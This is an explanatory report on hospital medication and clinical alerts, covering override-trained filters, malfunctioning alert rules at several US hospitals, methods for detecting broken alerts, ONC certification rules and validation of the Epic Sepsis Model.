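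If a volunteer's impact score depends on how many alerts disappear, it could favor trimming the most frequent alert, whether or not that alert was the least useful. The committees can guard against this by judging each alert by its purpose, but unless they also review charts, they cannot tell how many of the lost alerts were correct. Comparing the number of alerts before and after doesn't show this either, and the number also depends on how many patients the hospital treats and which alerts it adds in the meantime.

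Many hospitals find it hard to remove warnings. Hussain and colleagues mention safety concerns and pressure from patient safety groups, which can make a hospital look careless for switching a warning off. They cite a 2008 paper in which van der Sijs and colleagues examined frequently overridden drug alerts and found, in the words of its title, "limited opportunities" for turning them off safely. They also describe a 1997 plane crash that investigators linked to alarm fatigue. Control tower staff had disabled an altitude alarm because it gave so many false alarms.

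### Filters trained on past overrides

Reviewing alerts by hand takes time, and a large hospital logs millions of responses to them that a computer could search for patterns. Liu, Wright and colleagues (2024) used machine learning to predict which alerts clinicians would dismiss, then suggested changes that they estimated would cut the number of alerts by 9.3 percent.

To train such a filter, a team starts with the log of past alerts. Each alert is one example, described by facts known when it appeared, such as the drugs, the patient's age and test results, the ward, the clinician's job, and whether the same alert had appeared for that patient before. The label is whether the clinician accepted or overrode the alert. The model learns which combinations of facts tend to go with an override, and the team checks its predictions on alerts left out of the training data.

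The hospital can then have the software silence any new alert whose predicted chance of an override exceeds a threshold, say 98 percent. Or staff can look at which facts drive the predictions and rewrite the alert's rule. For example, if they find from the model that nearly everyone dismisses a vaccine reminder for patients in the operating room, they can stop showing it there. Rewriting the rule is safer because a person considers whether the pattern makes medical sense before the hospital removes an alert, and the suggestions by Liu and colleagues allow for that review.

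Both uses depend on the label, which records what clinicians did, not whether they were right. In the Boston audit of kidney alerts, clinicians overrode every alert. A filter trained on those overrides would have no accepted alerts to learn from and would suppress them all, including about 4,600 appropriate dose warnings. Its developers would see nothing wrong, because its predictions would match the log perfectly.

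High accuracy therefore means little, because it is easy to reach. At the Alabama hospital, a program that predicted an override for every allergy alert would have been right 98.9 percent of the time without using any information about the patient.

A filter can also make the override rate look better while patients lose protection. Suppose a hospital has two kinds of alert.

| | Alert X | Alert Y | Both |
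|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Correct | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Overridden | 198 | 80 | 278 |
| Override rate | 99% | 80% | 93% |

A filter with a 98 percent threshold would silence X and keep Y. The hospital's override rate would fall from 93 to 80 percent, and staff would have 200 fewer interruptions. But the filter would also remove 20 of the 25 correct warnings. X was the more accurate alert, with one correct warning in ten compared with one in twenty for Y.

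The error then becomes hard to discover. Clinicians cannot respond to an alert they never see, so the log contains no new evidence about X, and a filter retrained the next year on the remaining alerts has no basis for restoring it. If the danger behind X becomes more common, for example because a new drug comes into use, the data will not show it. A hospital could guard against this by continuing to show a small random share of the silenced alerts and having a reviewer check them against the charts. It could also read the comments clinicians type when they override alerts, which have helped to find broken alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital.

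Labels can also come from somewhere other than the alert window. For allergies, the Alabama researchers checked whether the patient had received the drug before. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, used doctors' orders instead of their responses to alerts. They trained models on the records of 2,878 heart surgery patients to estimate how likely a doctor would be to order a given drug or test for a patient in a given condition. They then generated alerts when the actual decision was very unlikely, such as leaving out a drug that similar patients nearly always received.

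Fifteen critical care experts judged whether a sample of 222 alerts was useful. Between 25 and 66 percent were true alerts, depending on the kind of decision, with the highest share among the most unusual ones. That is far above the 7.3 percent that reviewers found relevant in the Seoul emergency department, although the two studies dealt with different patients and decisions, and no doctor had to respond to these alerts during real work. The approach has a limitation similar to the filter's. If most doctors at the hospital make the same mistake, the model will not flag it because it is not unusual.

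### Treating an override as an opinion

In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose learning from overrides without assuming that every override is right. The researchers, who work at a company called Altitude, developed the idea while running software that recommends treatments for patients with chronic diseases. They borrow reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method AI developers use to train language models, in which people choose between two answers and a model learns to predict which one they will prefer. A doctor who rejects a recommendation and does something else has also chosen between two options.

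Singh and colleagues use heart failure to show how a simple filter goes wrong. Guidelines recommend a class of drugs called SGLT2 inhibitors, which lower the risk of a hospital stay for heart failure by about 26 percent. Suppose that 35 of 50 primary care clinicians reject the recommendation because they have never started a patient on these drugs and do not trust themselves to do it. A system that treats each override as evidence of poor advice would stop giving the recommendation. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. They want to keep the recommendation and help the clinicians carry it out.

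Their proposal sorts overrides into five types, each of which changes a different part of the system.

| Why the clinician overrode | What the system should change |
|---|---|
| Knows something about the patient that is missing from the record | Its description of the patient |
| Has the same information and disagrees | Its estimate of which treatment is best |
| Agrees, but lacks the time, staff or tools | Nothing, and the case is left out of training |
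| Has to follow a local protocol | Its description of the clinic's rules |
| Lacks the skill or confidence to do it | Its estimate of the clinician's capability |

The mathematics gives more weight to clinicians who are more capable in the relevant area. Write r for the recommended action and a for what the clinician did instead. Each has a value, R(r) and R(a), which depends on the patient's condition and on how the clinic is paid. The clinician's capability κ is a number between 0 and 1. The chance that the clinician prefers a to r is then

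P(a preferred to r) = σ(β × [R(a) − R(r)]), where β = β₀ + β₁κ

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and gives one half when the two actions are equally good. If a is better than r by one unit, then with invented values of 0.5 for β₀ and 3 for β₁, a clinician with a capability of 0.9 would choose a about 96 percent of the time, and one with a capability of 0.1 about 69 percent. The less capable clinician's choices are closer to random, so the system learns less from each one about which treatment is better.

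In theory, this handles the heart failure example well, but it handles alert fatigue less well. None of the five types covers dismissing an alert without reading it, and the proposal assumes that the clinician reviews the advice and weighs it against knowledge of the patient. An experienced doctor who closes every window by habit has a high capability score, so the system would treat those dismissals as expert disagreement and give them extra weight. Singh and colleagues do recognize the opposite problem, giving the example of a clinician who accepts 95 percent of recommendations without evaluating them, which makes the acceptances nearly worthless as evidence.

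Clinicians do not label their overrides by type, so the system also has to infer the type from patterns in the same overrides it is learning from. If many clinicians reject a treatment, they may lack the skill for it, or the treatment may be wrong for their patients, and the log of rejections will look much the same in both cases.

The stronger protection is that each record includes the patient's later outcomes, such as blood pressure after 30 days or a hospital stay within 90 days. A wrongly dismissed recommendation could then show up as worse outcomes, which a record of clicks would not reveal. But doctors treat sicker patients differently, so separating the effect of an override from the patient's condition is as hard here as in the Boston audits. The method also depends on repeated contact with the same patients. Singh and colleagues designed their system for chronic disease, and they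 regard medication alerts in hospitals as one-off events with little context and no follow-up.

The role of payment is more debatable. Singh and colleagues argue that the right action depends partly on the clinic's contract, and they favor contracts that pay for results. In a clinic that earns money from each visit, referring a patient to a specialist pays better than starting the drug at once, and a system trained there could learn to recommend the referral. They say tests of specific predictions are under way, but they have not yet reported results.

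### Which remedies were tested on patients

Of these remedies, only hard stops have been tested much on what happens to patients, and even there the evidence is uneven.

| Remedy | What researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Hard stop, Strom and colleagues' trial | Orders repeated within ten minutes, and delayed treatment |
| Hard stops, the Yale review | Mixed, with some studies of patients' health but no comparison of adverse events with soft stops |
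| Severity tiers, Paterno and colleagues | Alerts accepted |
| Alerts sent to pharmacists, Hussain and colleagues | Prescriptions changed after advice |
| Clean-up, McCoy and colleagues | Changes to alerts, and how often alerts fired |
| Filter, Liu and colleagues | Predicted dismissals, and alerts that could be cut |
| Overrides as preferences, Singh and colleagues | No results yet |

Trials of decision support in general also often measure only process. Chen, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System (CDSS)*, an unreviewed preprint, examined 106 randomized trials. In 60 of them, the main outcome measured only process, such as whether the doctor ordered the recommended drug, while in the other 46 it included a clinical measure. A process measure can be good evidence when earlier trials have shown that the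 drug helps, as they have for many guideline reminders. It is weaker evidence for a block or a filter, because the possible harm lies in the orders clinicians drop and the warnings they never see.

Alerts also compete with one another for attention, but few trials examined this. Of the 96 trials that tested alerts, only 14 measured alert fatigue, and only six of all 106 trials mentioned what other decision support the hospital was running. A new alert could therefore succeed in its trial by drawing attention away from older ones. Only four of the 106 trials described errors in how the software performed, and only three reported any continuing check that it still worked.

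## Brigham and Women's Hospital: alerts that broke and went unnoticed

Few trials of decision support include ongoing checks that the software still works. Brigham and Women's, the Boston hospital behind many of the override audits, had no such check and discovered a broken alert by accident. In February 2013 Adam Wright, a researcher there, was demonstrating the hospital's outpatient record system for a study comparing several vendors' products. When he opened the files of some test patients to show how the system reminds doctors about overdue blood tests, no reminder appeared.

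Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced this malfunction and three others. The hospital had written its own record system, so the team could read the source code, search the alert logs and interview the developers. Researchers at hospitals with commercial software often cannot do all three.

### A drug code that changed

The missing reminder concerned amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats that commonly makes the thyroid gland underactive. It should have appeared for any patient who had taken the drug for at least a year and had gone a year without a thyroid test. The rule identified amiodarone by its number in the system's drug list. In November 2009 that number changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. The staff fixed the rule the day after the demonstration, more than three years after the number changed.

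The fault was hard to see because many of the reminders kept coming. Patients who were already taking amiodarone kept the old number in their records, so the rule still worked for them. It failed only for patients who started the drug after the change, and because they were not due a reminder until they had taken it for a year, the fault had no effect for the first twelve months. After that, reminders slowly became less frequent as patients with the old number stopped taking the drug and patients with the new number replaced them.

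To estimate how many reminders were missing, the team took the daily counts from before and after the faulty period and fitted a linear model to them. The model allowed for the growth in alerts over time and for weekends, when far fewer appear:

expected alerts on a day = a + b × date + c × weekend

Here "weekend" is 1 on a Saturday or Sunday and 0 on other days, and a, b and c are the values that best fit the normal days. The team added up the model's expected counts for the faulty period and got 33,293 reminders. According to the log, the system had shown 23,519, so 9,774 were missing, or 29 percent of the expected number.

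That estimate depends on the trend staying linear. If doctors had prescribed less amiodarone in those years for other reasons, the true shortfall would be smaller. The estimate also counts reminders, and the system could show the same reminder many times for one patient, so the number of patients affected must be well below 9,774. The team did not estimate how many of them went without a thyroid test.

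### A rule that no child could meet

After the demonstration, the team graphed the daily count for each of the system's 201 active alerts and looked through the graphs by eye. A reminder about lead tests stood out immediately. Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children, and the system reminded doctors to order one for any child between 23 and 29 months old who had no result from the previous six months. In 2009 this reminder suddenly began firing less often and then stopped, and in 2011 it resumed just as suddenly. The equivalent reminders for children aged one, three and four continued as usual.

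The cause was hard to find. The staff who edit the rules are supposed to record every change in a separate database, but it had no entries for this rule since 2006. An automatic log, which few people knew existed, suggested that somebody had edited the rule around the times it stopped and restarted, but a software fault in the log made it impossible to work out the order or dates of the edits. The team eventually restored backup tapes from a month before and a month after the malfunction and compared the two versions of the rule.

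Someone had added two conditions, one about the patient's sex and one about smoking, without specifying which answers should count. The software treated each unfinished condition as false, so the rule could not fire for any child. Wright and colleagues suspect that an editor meant to change a different rule and opened this one by mistake. If so, any testing at the time would have focused on the intended rule.

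The malfunction lasted 850 days. By the model's estimate, 176,708 reminders were missing, or about 208 a day. Far fewer children were involved, because the system generated the reminder again whenever a new user opened the chart or somebody changed it.

The reminder for a legally required lead test stopped appearing completely for more than two years, so the slow decline that hid the amiodarone fault cannot explain why this one lasted so long. Whoever deleted the two conditions in 2011 also left no note. A doctor may have complained, or an editor may have found the conditions odd and removed them. Doctors may have ordered lead tests without needing a reminder, assumed the reminders were working because they still saw them for children of other ages, or stopped reading reminders altogether. The logs are consistent with all of these explanations.

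### Two faults that users reported

The other two malfunctions produced too many alerts. One began during an upgrade to the record system, when a programmer added a command to tidy the code that handles reminders. The change should not have affected what doctors saw, but reminders began to appear for the wrong patients, often several times. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with suggestions for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests. While the fault lasted, the system showed 1,240,017 alerts instead of the expected 380,835. Many users reported the problem immediately.

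The other fault affected a reminder to prescribe aspirin or a similar anti-clotting drug to patients with coronary artery disease. The software used an outside service that sorts drugs into classes to check whether a patient was already taking one. After staff restarted the service's server, a database problem stopped it from matching any drug to the relevant classes. The reminder then appeared for every patient with the disease, including those already on aspirin. Users began reporting the problem almost immediately, but the hospital took 19 days to find the cause and fix it.

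| Alert | What went wrong | How long it lasted | Estimated effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid tests for patients on amiodarone | The drug's number changed | About 39 months | 9,774 missing | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead tests for two-year-olds | Somebody added unfinished conditions | 850 days | 176,708 missing | Graphs the team drew later |
| Reminders across the whole system | Software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 surplus | Users reported it at once |
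| Aspirin and similar drugs in heart disease | Outside drug service failed | 19 days | 69,592 surplus | Users reported it almost at once |

The paper is not entirely consistent about the last column. Its methods section says the team found every fault except the amiodarone one by examining the logs, but its account of the two faults that caused excess alerts says users reported them. Both can be true if users complained at the time and the researchers rediscovered the spikes years later.

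### Why a missing alert is hard to notice

A doctor who sees a mammogram reminder for a baby boy can tell that something is wrong without knowing how the software works. A missing alert is harder to notice, because the doctor would have to remember both that the patient needed a thyroid test and that the software should have suggested it. A doctor who remembers the test simply orders it, so those who forget it and need the alert are the least likely to discover that it has stopped appearing.

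*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018), a later and larger collection of faults, is consistent with this. It covers 68 cases from 14 American health care organizations, gathered through interviews, a survey and searches of alert logs. It classifies them by cause, how people discovered them, when they began and their effect. Alerts appeared when they should not have in 33 cases and failed to appear in 18. In 14 more, the alert reached the right patients with the wrong text or suggested action, and in the last three it slowed the record system down.

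In one case, a hospital relied on an outside service to judge whether the scans doctors ordered were appropriate. A connection fault cut off the results for four days, and an alert that normally appeared more than 1,000 times a day stopped appearing. Nobody complained, and the hospital found out because automated monitoring flagged the drop to zero.

Users reported 37 of the 68 malfunctions, reviews of alert logs found 17, and testing found five. These figures overstate how well users detect malfunctions, because most of the cases came from asking people about faults they already knew of. The researchers' own searches were the only way to include malfunctions that nobody had noticed.

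The same bias affects the survey in the 2016 paper, in which 27 of 29 chief medical information officers (the physicians in charge of a hospital's clinical software) said their organization had experienced at least one malfunction. Eleven reported four or more a year. Officers again usually learned of malfunctions from user reports, which 24 of them named, while only six mentioned reviewing reports on how the alerts performed. None was totally confident that the existing checks would catch every fault before it reached users. The officers were volunteers from a mailing list, so these numbers are weak evidence of how common malfunctions are nationally.

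The most common causes in the 68 cases were mistakes in building a correctly designed rule (14), mistakes in the design itself (11), new codes that nobody added to the rule (10) and defects in the record software (10). Seven faults arose when staff moved a rule from the test system to the live one. Some organizations had to rebuild each rule by hand at every stage, and some also had a policy against testing in the live system.

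### What clinicians typed when they dismissed alerts

Wright and colleagues were surprised that users often knew about malfunctions while the hospital's software developers and safety leaders mostly did not. Some of what users knew was recorded in the alert logs, in comments that clinicians could type when they overrode an alert. The system stored these comments for audit, not for reporting faults, and nobody checked them for signs of broken alerts until a student researcher, Dinesh Banjara, noticed how angry some of them were.

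Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Cranky comments*, followed this up across Partners HealthCare, the group that includes Brigham and Women's, which by then used Epic, a commercial record system. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules showed users at least one alert, and users left ten or more comments on 120 of them. Aaron read up to 50 comments for each of the 120 rules and checked them against the patient's chart and the rule's logic, and Wright reviewed the findings. They classed 62 rules as broken and another 13 as working but needing improvement because they did not account for something important in the chart. These 75 rules were 62.5 percent of those examined and 26.6 percent of all 282.

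One of the broken rules was for patients taking digoxin, a heart drug that becomes more dangerous when potassium is low. It was meant to warn doctors if a patient's potassium was below 3.0 or had not been tested in the last 90 days, but doctors wrote comments such as "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3" (K is the symbol for potassium). The rule misfired because the laboratory enters a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number when a blood sample is spoiled, and the rule responded to the word with a warning. After the repair, the alert appeared 474 times a week, down from 977.

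Some of the 503 lost warnings may have been correct. Aaron and colleagues describe the repaired rule as firing only on a numeric result below 3.0. If that description is complete, the repair also removed the warnings about patients with no recent test, whom the original rule was supposed to catch.

Other comments were nearly enough on their own to identify the fault. A rule recommending a beta blocker, a common heart drug, kept appearing for patients already taking one, carvedilol, because the drug database listed it in a separate class. One doctor typed "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" and another typed "you are stupid". A rule about blood tests for cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system, also fired for patients who used it only as eye drops. Correcting that rule did not significantly reduce alerts, so a fault can be irritating even if it is rare.

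Aaron and colleagues called a rule broken if they found a single alert that contradicted its stated logic, so the 26.6 percent figure does not mean that a quarter of the alerts on screen were wrong. A rule that misfired once in 50 sampled comments counts the same as one that misfired half the time, and clinicians presumably commented more on misfires than on correct alerts. The figure is also too low as a count of rules with some fault, because the researchers did not examine the 162 rules with few or no comments, and comments would not reveal a rule that never fired.

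### Finding the useful comments

The 120 rules had 36,369 comments in total, so Aaron and colleagues tested three automatic ways of choosing which rules to review first. The first and simplest ranked rules by the share of their alerts that drew any comment. The second ranked them by the share of their comments that contained words, phrases or punctuation from a list suggesting annoyance. For the third, Aaron marked ten comments per rule as worth investigating or not, and the team used them to train a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model that learns which words and word pairs are more common in one group than in the other.

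| Ranking method | Faulty rules among the top 20 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts with a comment | 8 | 0.487 |
| List of annoyed words and punctuation | 16 | 0.723 |
| Naive Bayes classifier | 17 | 0.738 |

The area under the curve is the chance that a ranking puts a randomly chosen faulty rule above a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than shuffling. Of the 120 rules, 75 were faulty, so a shuffled list would have 12 or 13 faulty rules in its top 20 on average. Ranking by the number of comments did worse than a shuffled list would.

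Aaron and colleagues do not explain why. A likely reason is that clinicians typically use the comment box to record something about the patient, as Rubins, McCoy and colleagues found in *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (2022). They sampled 200 pieces of feedback from two health systems. In 22 percent, clinicians gave a clinical reason for the override, such as "Patient discharging today", and in 10 percent they accepted the alert or supplied information it had requested. They said the alert was plainly wrong for the patient in only 19 percent. A sound rule that invites explanation will collect plenty of comments, but a rule that misfires constantly may have a low share because each alert that clinicians dismiss without commenting increases the denominator.

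The word list and the classifier probably look a little better in this test than they would elsewhere. Aaron chose which comments looked worth investigating and later judged the rules partly by their comments, so the test measures how well both methods predict which rules a reviewer would look into, and only indirectly how well they predict which rules are faulty. The difference between the two was small, and the classifier took much more work. Comments average 25 characters, so instead of using either method to choose which to read, staff now read all of the previous day's comments in a daily email, with the cranky ones highlighted.

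Rubins and colleagues describe how this worked at the same organization, by then called Mass General Brigham, and at Vanderbilt, the Nashville medical center that ran the Clickbusters program. At both organizations, users could also click a smiling, neutral or frowning face on any alert to send a message straight to the people who maintained it. Users sent far fewer comments this way, 2,639 in about three and a half years against 623,270 override comments, but these comments revealed problems faster.

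Staff at one site had built a warning for anesthesiologists about patients taking monoamine oxidase inhibitors, antidepressants that can interact with drugs given during surgery. Somebody changed the rule to fire for every adult, to make it easier to take a screenshot for a document, and that version accidentally went into the live system. Complaints began arriving within minutes of the clinics opening, though the help desk was much slower to pass on the same complaint. The team fixed the rule within four hours, after the warning had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters.

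This case is fairly good evidence that people who dismiss most alerts can still recognize a broken one. Users at Mass General Brigham clicked a face on about three alerts in 10,000, and users at Vanderbilt did so about a tenth as often. Even at the higher rate, 2,000 showings of an ordinary alert would produce less than one click on average, yet this one drew complaints almost at once. Clinicians don't need to be especially attentive for this to work. If thousands of people see the fault, one report is enough, as long as somebody reads it.

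Reading the comments takes staff time as well as software. The Mass General Brigham team spends about an hour each working day on override comments, and another half hour on cases that need a closer look at the chart. Smaller hospitals may not have the staff for this. Some clinicians also misunderstood the comment box, typing their passwords into it or leaving messages such as "please discuss with patient" for colleagues who would never see them.

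### Watching how often alerts fire

Counting alerts can reveal a rule that has stopped firing, which comments cannot. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, tried this on five years of records from Oregon Health and Science University, a hospital in Portland that used Epic. One researcher looked at graphs of 226 rules and picked out 21 with odd patterns. Four of these rules had malfunctioned, and eight had harmless explanations. The team could not determine whether the other nine had malfunctioned, partly because editing a rule in this system overwrote the earlier version.

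Neither the hospital's users nor its analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions, three of which had silenced an alert. One alert steered doctors to a safer way of ordering the anticoagulant enoxaparin, using a rule that depended on a dummy entry in the drug list. When pharmacy staff rebuilt the list, the real drug replaced the dummy entry, and the alert went from appearing about 60 to 100 times a month to fewer than ten. Another rule checked that a cancer clinic had recorded each patient's height, which doctors need for chemotherapy doses. It stopped working when the hospital discontinued the clinic's department code in the software. A third, about flu vaccines, stayed off for two winters because the analyst who switched it on each autumn was on leave both times.

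The fourth malfunction produced extra alerts, but nobody reported it. In October 2010 somebody edited a rule about drugs for heart disease, and the alert began to appear at least twice as often as its usual 200 times a month. The edit should have made the alert rarer, and the pharmacy staff could not explain the rise or the later fall. Users can evidently mistake a few hundred plausible extra reminders a month for ordinary ones. By contrast, the surplus faults that Boston's users reported quickly had more than tripled the number of alerts.

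Kassakian and colleagues also tested control charts, a method from factory quality control that a computer can apply without anybody looking at a graph. The chart for a count has an average line and a limit on either side of it:

limits = average ± 3 × √average

If an alert appears 81 times in an average month, the square root is 9, so the chart flags any month below 54 or above 108. The team added tests for smaller but persistent changes, such as eight points in a row on the same side of the average, or six in a row that steadily rise or fall. Either test could in principle detect a slow decline like that of the amiodarone reminder.

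The charts suited the 154 of 226 rules that had a stable enough history. They flagged 18 of the 19 rules in that group that the researcher had picked out by eye, along with 44 others. That gives a positive predictive value of 29 percent, but this measures only agreement with one person's judgment. The team could confirm a malfunction in about one in twenty of the rules the charts flagged, and did not investigate the 44 extra ones. Analysts who received all 62 warnings would, like the doctors, face a long list of mostly false alarms.

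This kind of chart also needs a period when the rule worked, for comparison. Of the 68 malfunctions collected, 37 had existed since the rule went live, and their alert counts may never have changed. Aaron and colleagues point out that comments can expose such a rule. This may be why the Boston team found 75 faulty rules by reading comments while the Portland team confirmed only four using graphs, although the two teams also defined a fault differently. Partners now uses both methods and also tracks changes to rules and to the codes they depend on.

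Both methods provide little information about the warnings that clinicians dismiss most. Kassakian and colleagues left out drug-interaction checks because an outside company supplies them, and Rubins and colleagues left out medication warnings in general. Clinicians who override nine in ten interaction alerts may be worse at spotting a broken one than the users in these studies.

### Starting from the most dismissed alerts

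A more recent method, described in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025), begins with the override count. The team examined about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, from January to June 2023. They also left out drug-interaction and allergy alerts. Eleven of the 1,500 alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The team sorted alerts by how often users overrode them and by whether the daily count had at least doubled or halved, and checked whether particular sites, wards or professions were responsible. They then showed the results to a panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical staff, who could consider all the top alerts in one meeting.

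Eight of the 11 alerts had been steady throughout the period. The most common one warned that nobody had verified the patient's home medications. Users overrode it 99 percent of the time, often because a physician had opened the form before the pharmacist had finished with it. The other three alerts had risen sharply. One of them, which warned that a patient with an infection was not under the right isolation precautions, jumped in April 2023, mostly at one site. The panel did not recognize this alert, so the team interviewed technical staff and people from the site.

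The team found no error in the logic. The increase coincided with the end of universal masking for COVID-19, when Mayo began to require masks only around high-risk patients. The alert was originally for infection control staff, but a later change made it interrupt bedside nurses, many of them new, who felt that handling it was not their job. The team recommended sending it silently to infection control staff only. A change outside the software can make a correct rule less useful, and it can also make a predictive model less accurate, as the next section shows.

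Al Wahsh and colleagues call their most overridden alerts the "most malfunctioning", which overstates the evidence. The Boston audits showed that clinicians can override a properly working alert for good or bad reasons, and several of the eight alerts existed to satisfy regulators. Screening by overrides is an efficient way to find nuisance alerts, but it would miss the failures of the lead and amiodarone reminders, because clinicians cannot override an alert that does not appear.

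A high override rate is also a poor sign of a fault when the normal rate is high. *Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction to Improve Mature Organizational Clinical Decision Support Processes* (2026) describes a new alert that an organization withdrew within ten days, although several committees had approved it. The alert appeared 1,866 times in five days, and users dismissed it 91 percent of the time. That rate would have been normal for many of the alerts described earlier, including working ones. This alert stood out because users complained that it disrupted their work and seemed to be malfunctioning.

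### What US rules require

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies health record software. Hospitals and doctors need certified software to take part in a Medicare program that affects their payments. Since January 1, 2025, ONC has applied a new standard for decision support interventions, which include alerts and warnings.

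Under the standard, users must be able to send feedback electronically about an "evidence-based" intervention. ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) says the software must record at least the intervention, the action taken, any feedback, the user, the date and the location. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) adds that a limited set of users must be able to export these records in a form a computer can process. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encourages clinicians to ask their software company how and when they will get the function.

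This would have made the Boston comments easier to collect, but it is a requirement on the software, so a hospital could still store every complaint and have nobody read them, as happened at Partners. The records would also omit alerts that failed to appear, because users comment on alerts they have seen. Wright and colleagues made a similar criticism of an earlier ONC proposal to record how users respond to alerts. They supported it as a baseline but wanted tools that look for malfunctions across patients. The feedback requirement also does not cover predictive interventions, which ONC defines separately as technology that derives its output from training data.

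In December 2025 ONC proposed to loosen its certification rules by removing 34 of 60 criteria and revising seven, including the decision support standard. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* says the revision would remove all the "model card" requirements, which make developers disclose information about how they designed and tested a tool. According to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*, the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support standard unchanged.

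ONC went ahead with that part. The final rule, published on October 28, 2026, removes only 14 criteria but does drop the disclosure requirements for decision support, along with a duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). It takes effect on December 28, 2026, and some provisions follow on January 1, 2027, so the looser rules were not yet in force at the end of November 2026. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) does not list the feedback function among the changes to decision support, so developers will probably still have to provide it.

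## The Epic Sepsis Model: ignored alerts and a change in the patients

Most of the rules that failed in Boston and Portland did so because someone had changed a code, a condition or the surrounding software. A predictive model can lose accuracy without any such change if the patients change. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with Epic's record software. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the model's alerts after nurses complained that there were too many.

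### From a score to an alert

Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. It is a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies facts from the patient's record by weights, adds them up and turns the sum into a probability:

score = 100 × σ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are facts such as an order for antibiotics, the b's are the weights, and σ is the same function as in the formula for clinicians' preferences. Epic developed and tested the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters.

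The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the score represents the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. The software alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold that each hospital chooses. Michigan used 6 on its wards, and many other hospitals use 5 or 6.

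At such a threshold, many false alerts are unavoidable. Even if the scores were perfectly calibrated, so that predicted risks matched the observed rates, a patient with a score of exactly 6 would have a 94 percent chance of not developing sepsis in the next six hours. Hospitals accept these false alerts because early treatment can save lives.

### The validation at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis using federal surveillance criteria, or diagnosis codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ failure. The table shows how the stays divide at the threshold of 6. The paper's abstract gives the totals and the number of missed cases, and the other cells follow by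 subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18 percent of hospital stays but only a third of those with sepsis. Its positive predictive value was 12 percent, so even staff who responded only to the first alert for each patient would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis.

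The model's area under the curve was 0.63, where 0.5 would be no better than chance, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap to two choices Epic made when developing the model. Epic identified cases by billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and it dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team discarded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, the paper's senior researcher, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and the two sides defined sepsis differently.

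The difference matters because an alert is only useful if it arrives before the doctor has thought of sepsis. Michigan researchers raised the same problem again in a later study, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). They suspect that some of the model's data reflects clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis, since patients don't get blood cultures or antibiotics until somebody thinks they are ill. A model that learns from those orders can score well in a test even if its alerts add nothing to what the doctor already knows.

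The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, of whom 183 had not received timely antibiotics. Clinicians had treated the other 660 promptly without needing the alert. By this measure, about one in 38 of all flagged hospital stays, including those without sepsis, gave clinicians a chance to treat a patient sooner.

The paper infers from the number of these alerts that they created "a large burden of alert fatigue". Neither it nor any other study of the model described here measured how often staff dismissed an alert or whether they became less responsive.

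### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes Epic as saying that the researchers had tested a "hypothetical configuration" without the tuning a hospital should do first. Epic said the researchers' threshold was low and would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while ward doctors and nurses should have a higher one.

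The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts but missed more cases. It would not have changed the area under the curve, which is calculated across all thresholds.

Epic's better argument is that the model would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis whom staff might otherwise have missed. (They were 7 percent of all patients with sepsis. Jercich's article mistakenly describes them as 7 percent of the patients whom clinicians missed.) A hospital could reasonably decide that treating 183 patients earlier is worth 6,971 evaluations. But that benefit depends on nurses taking every alert seriously when only about one in 38 identifies such a patient.

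### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of the model that adds up the results of many small decision trees. Each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organizations still had the original.

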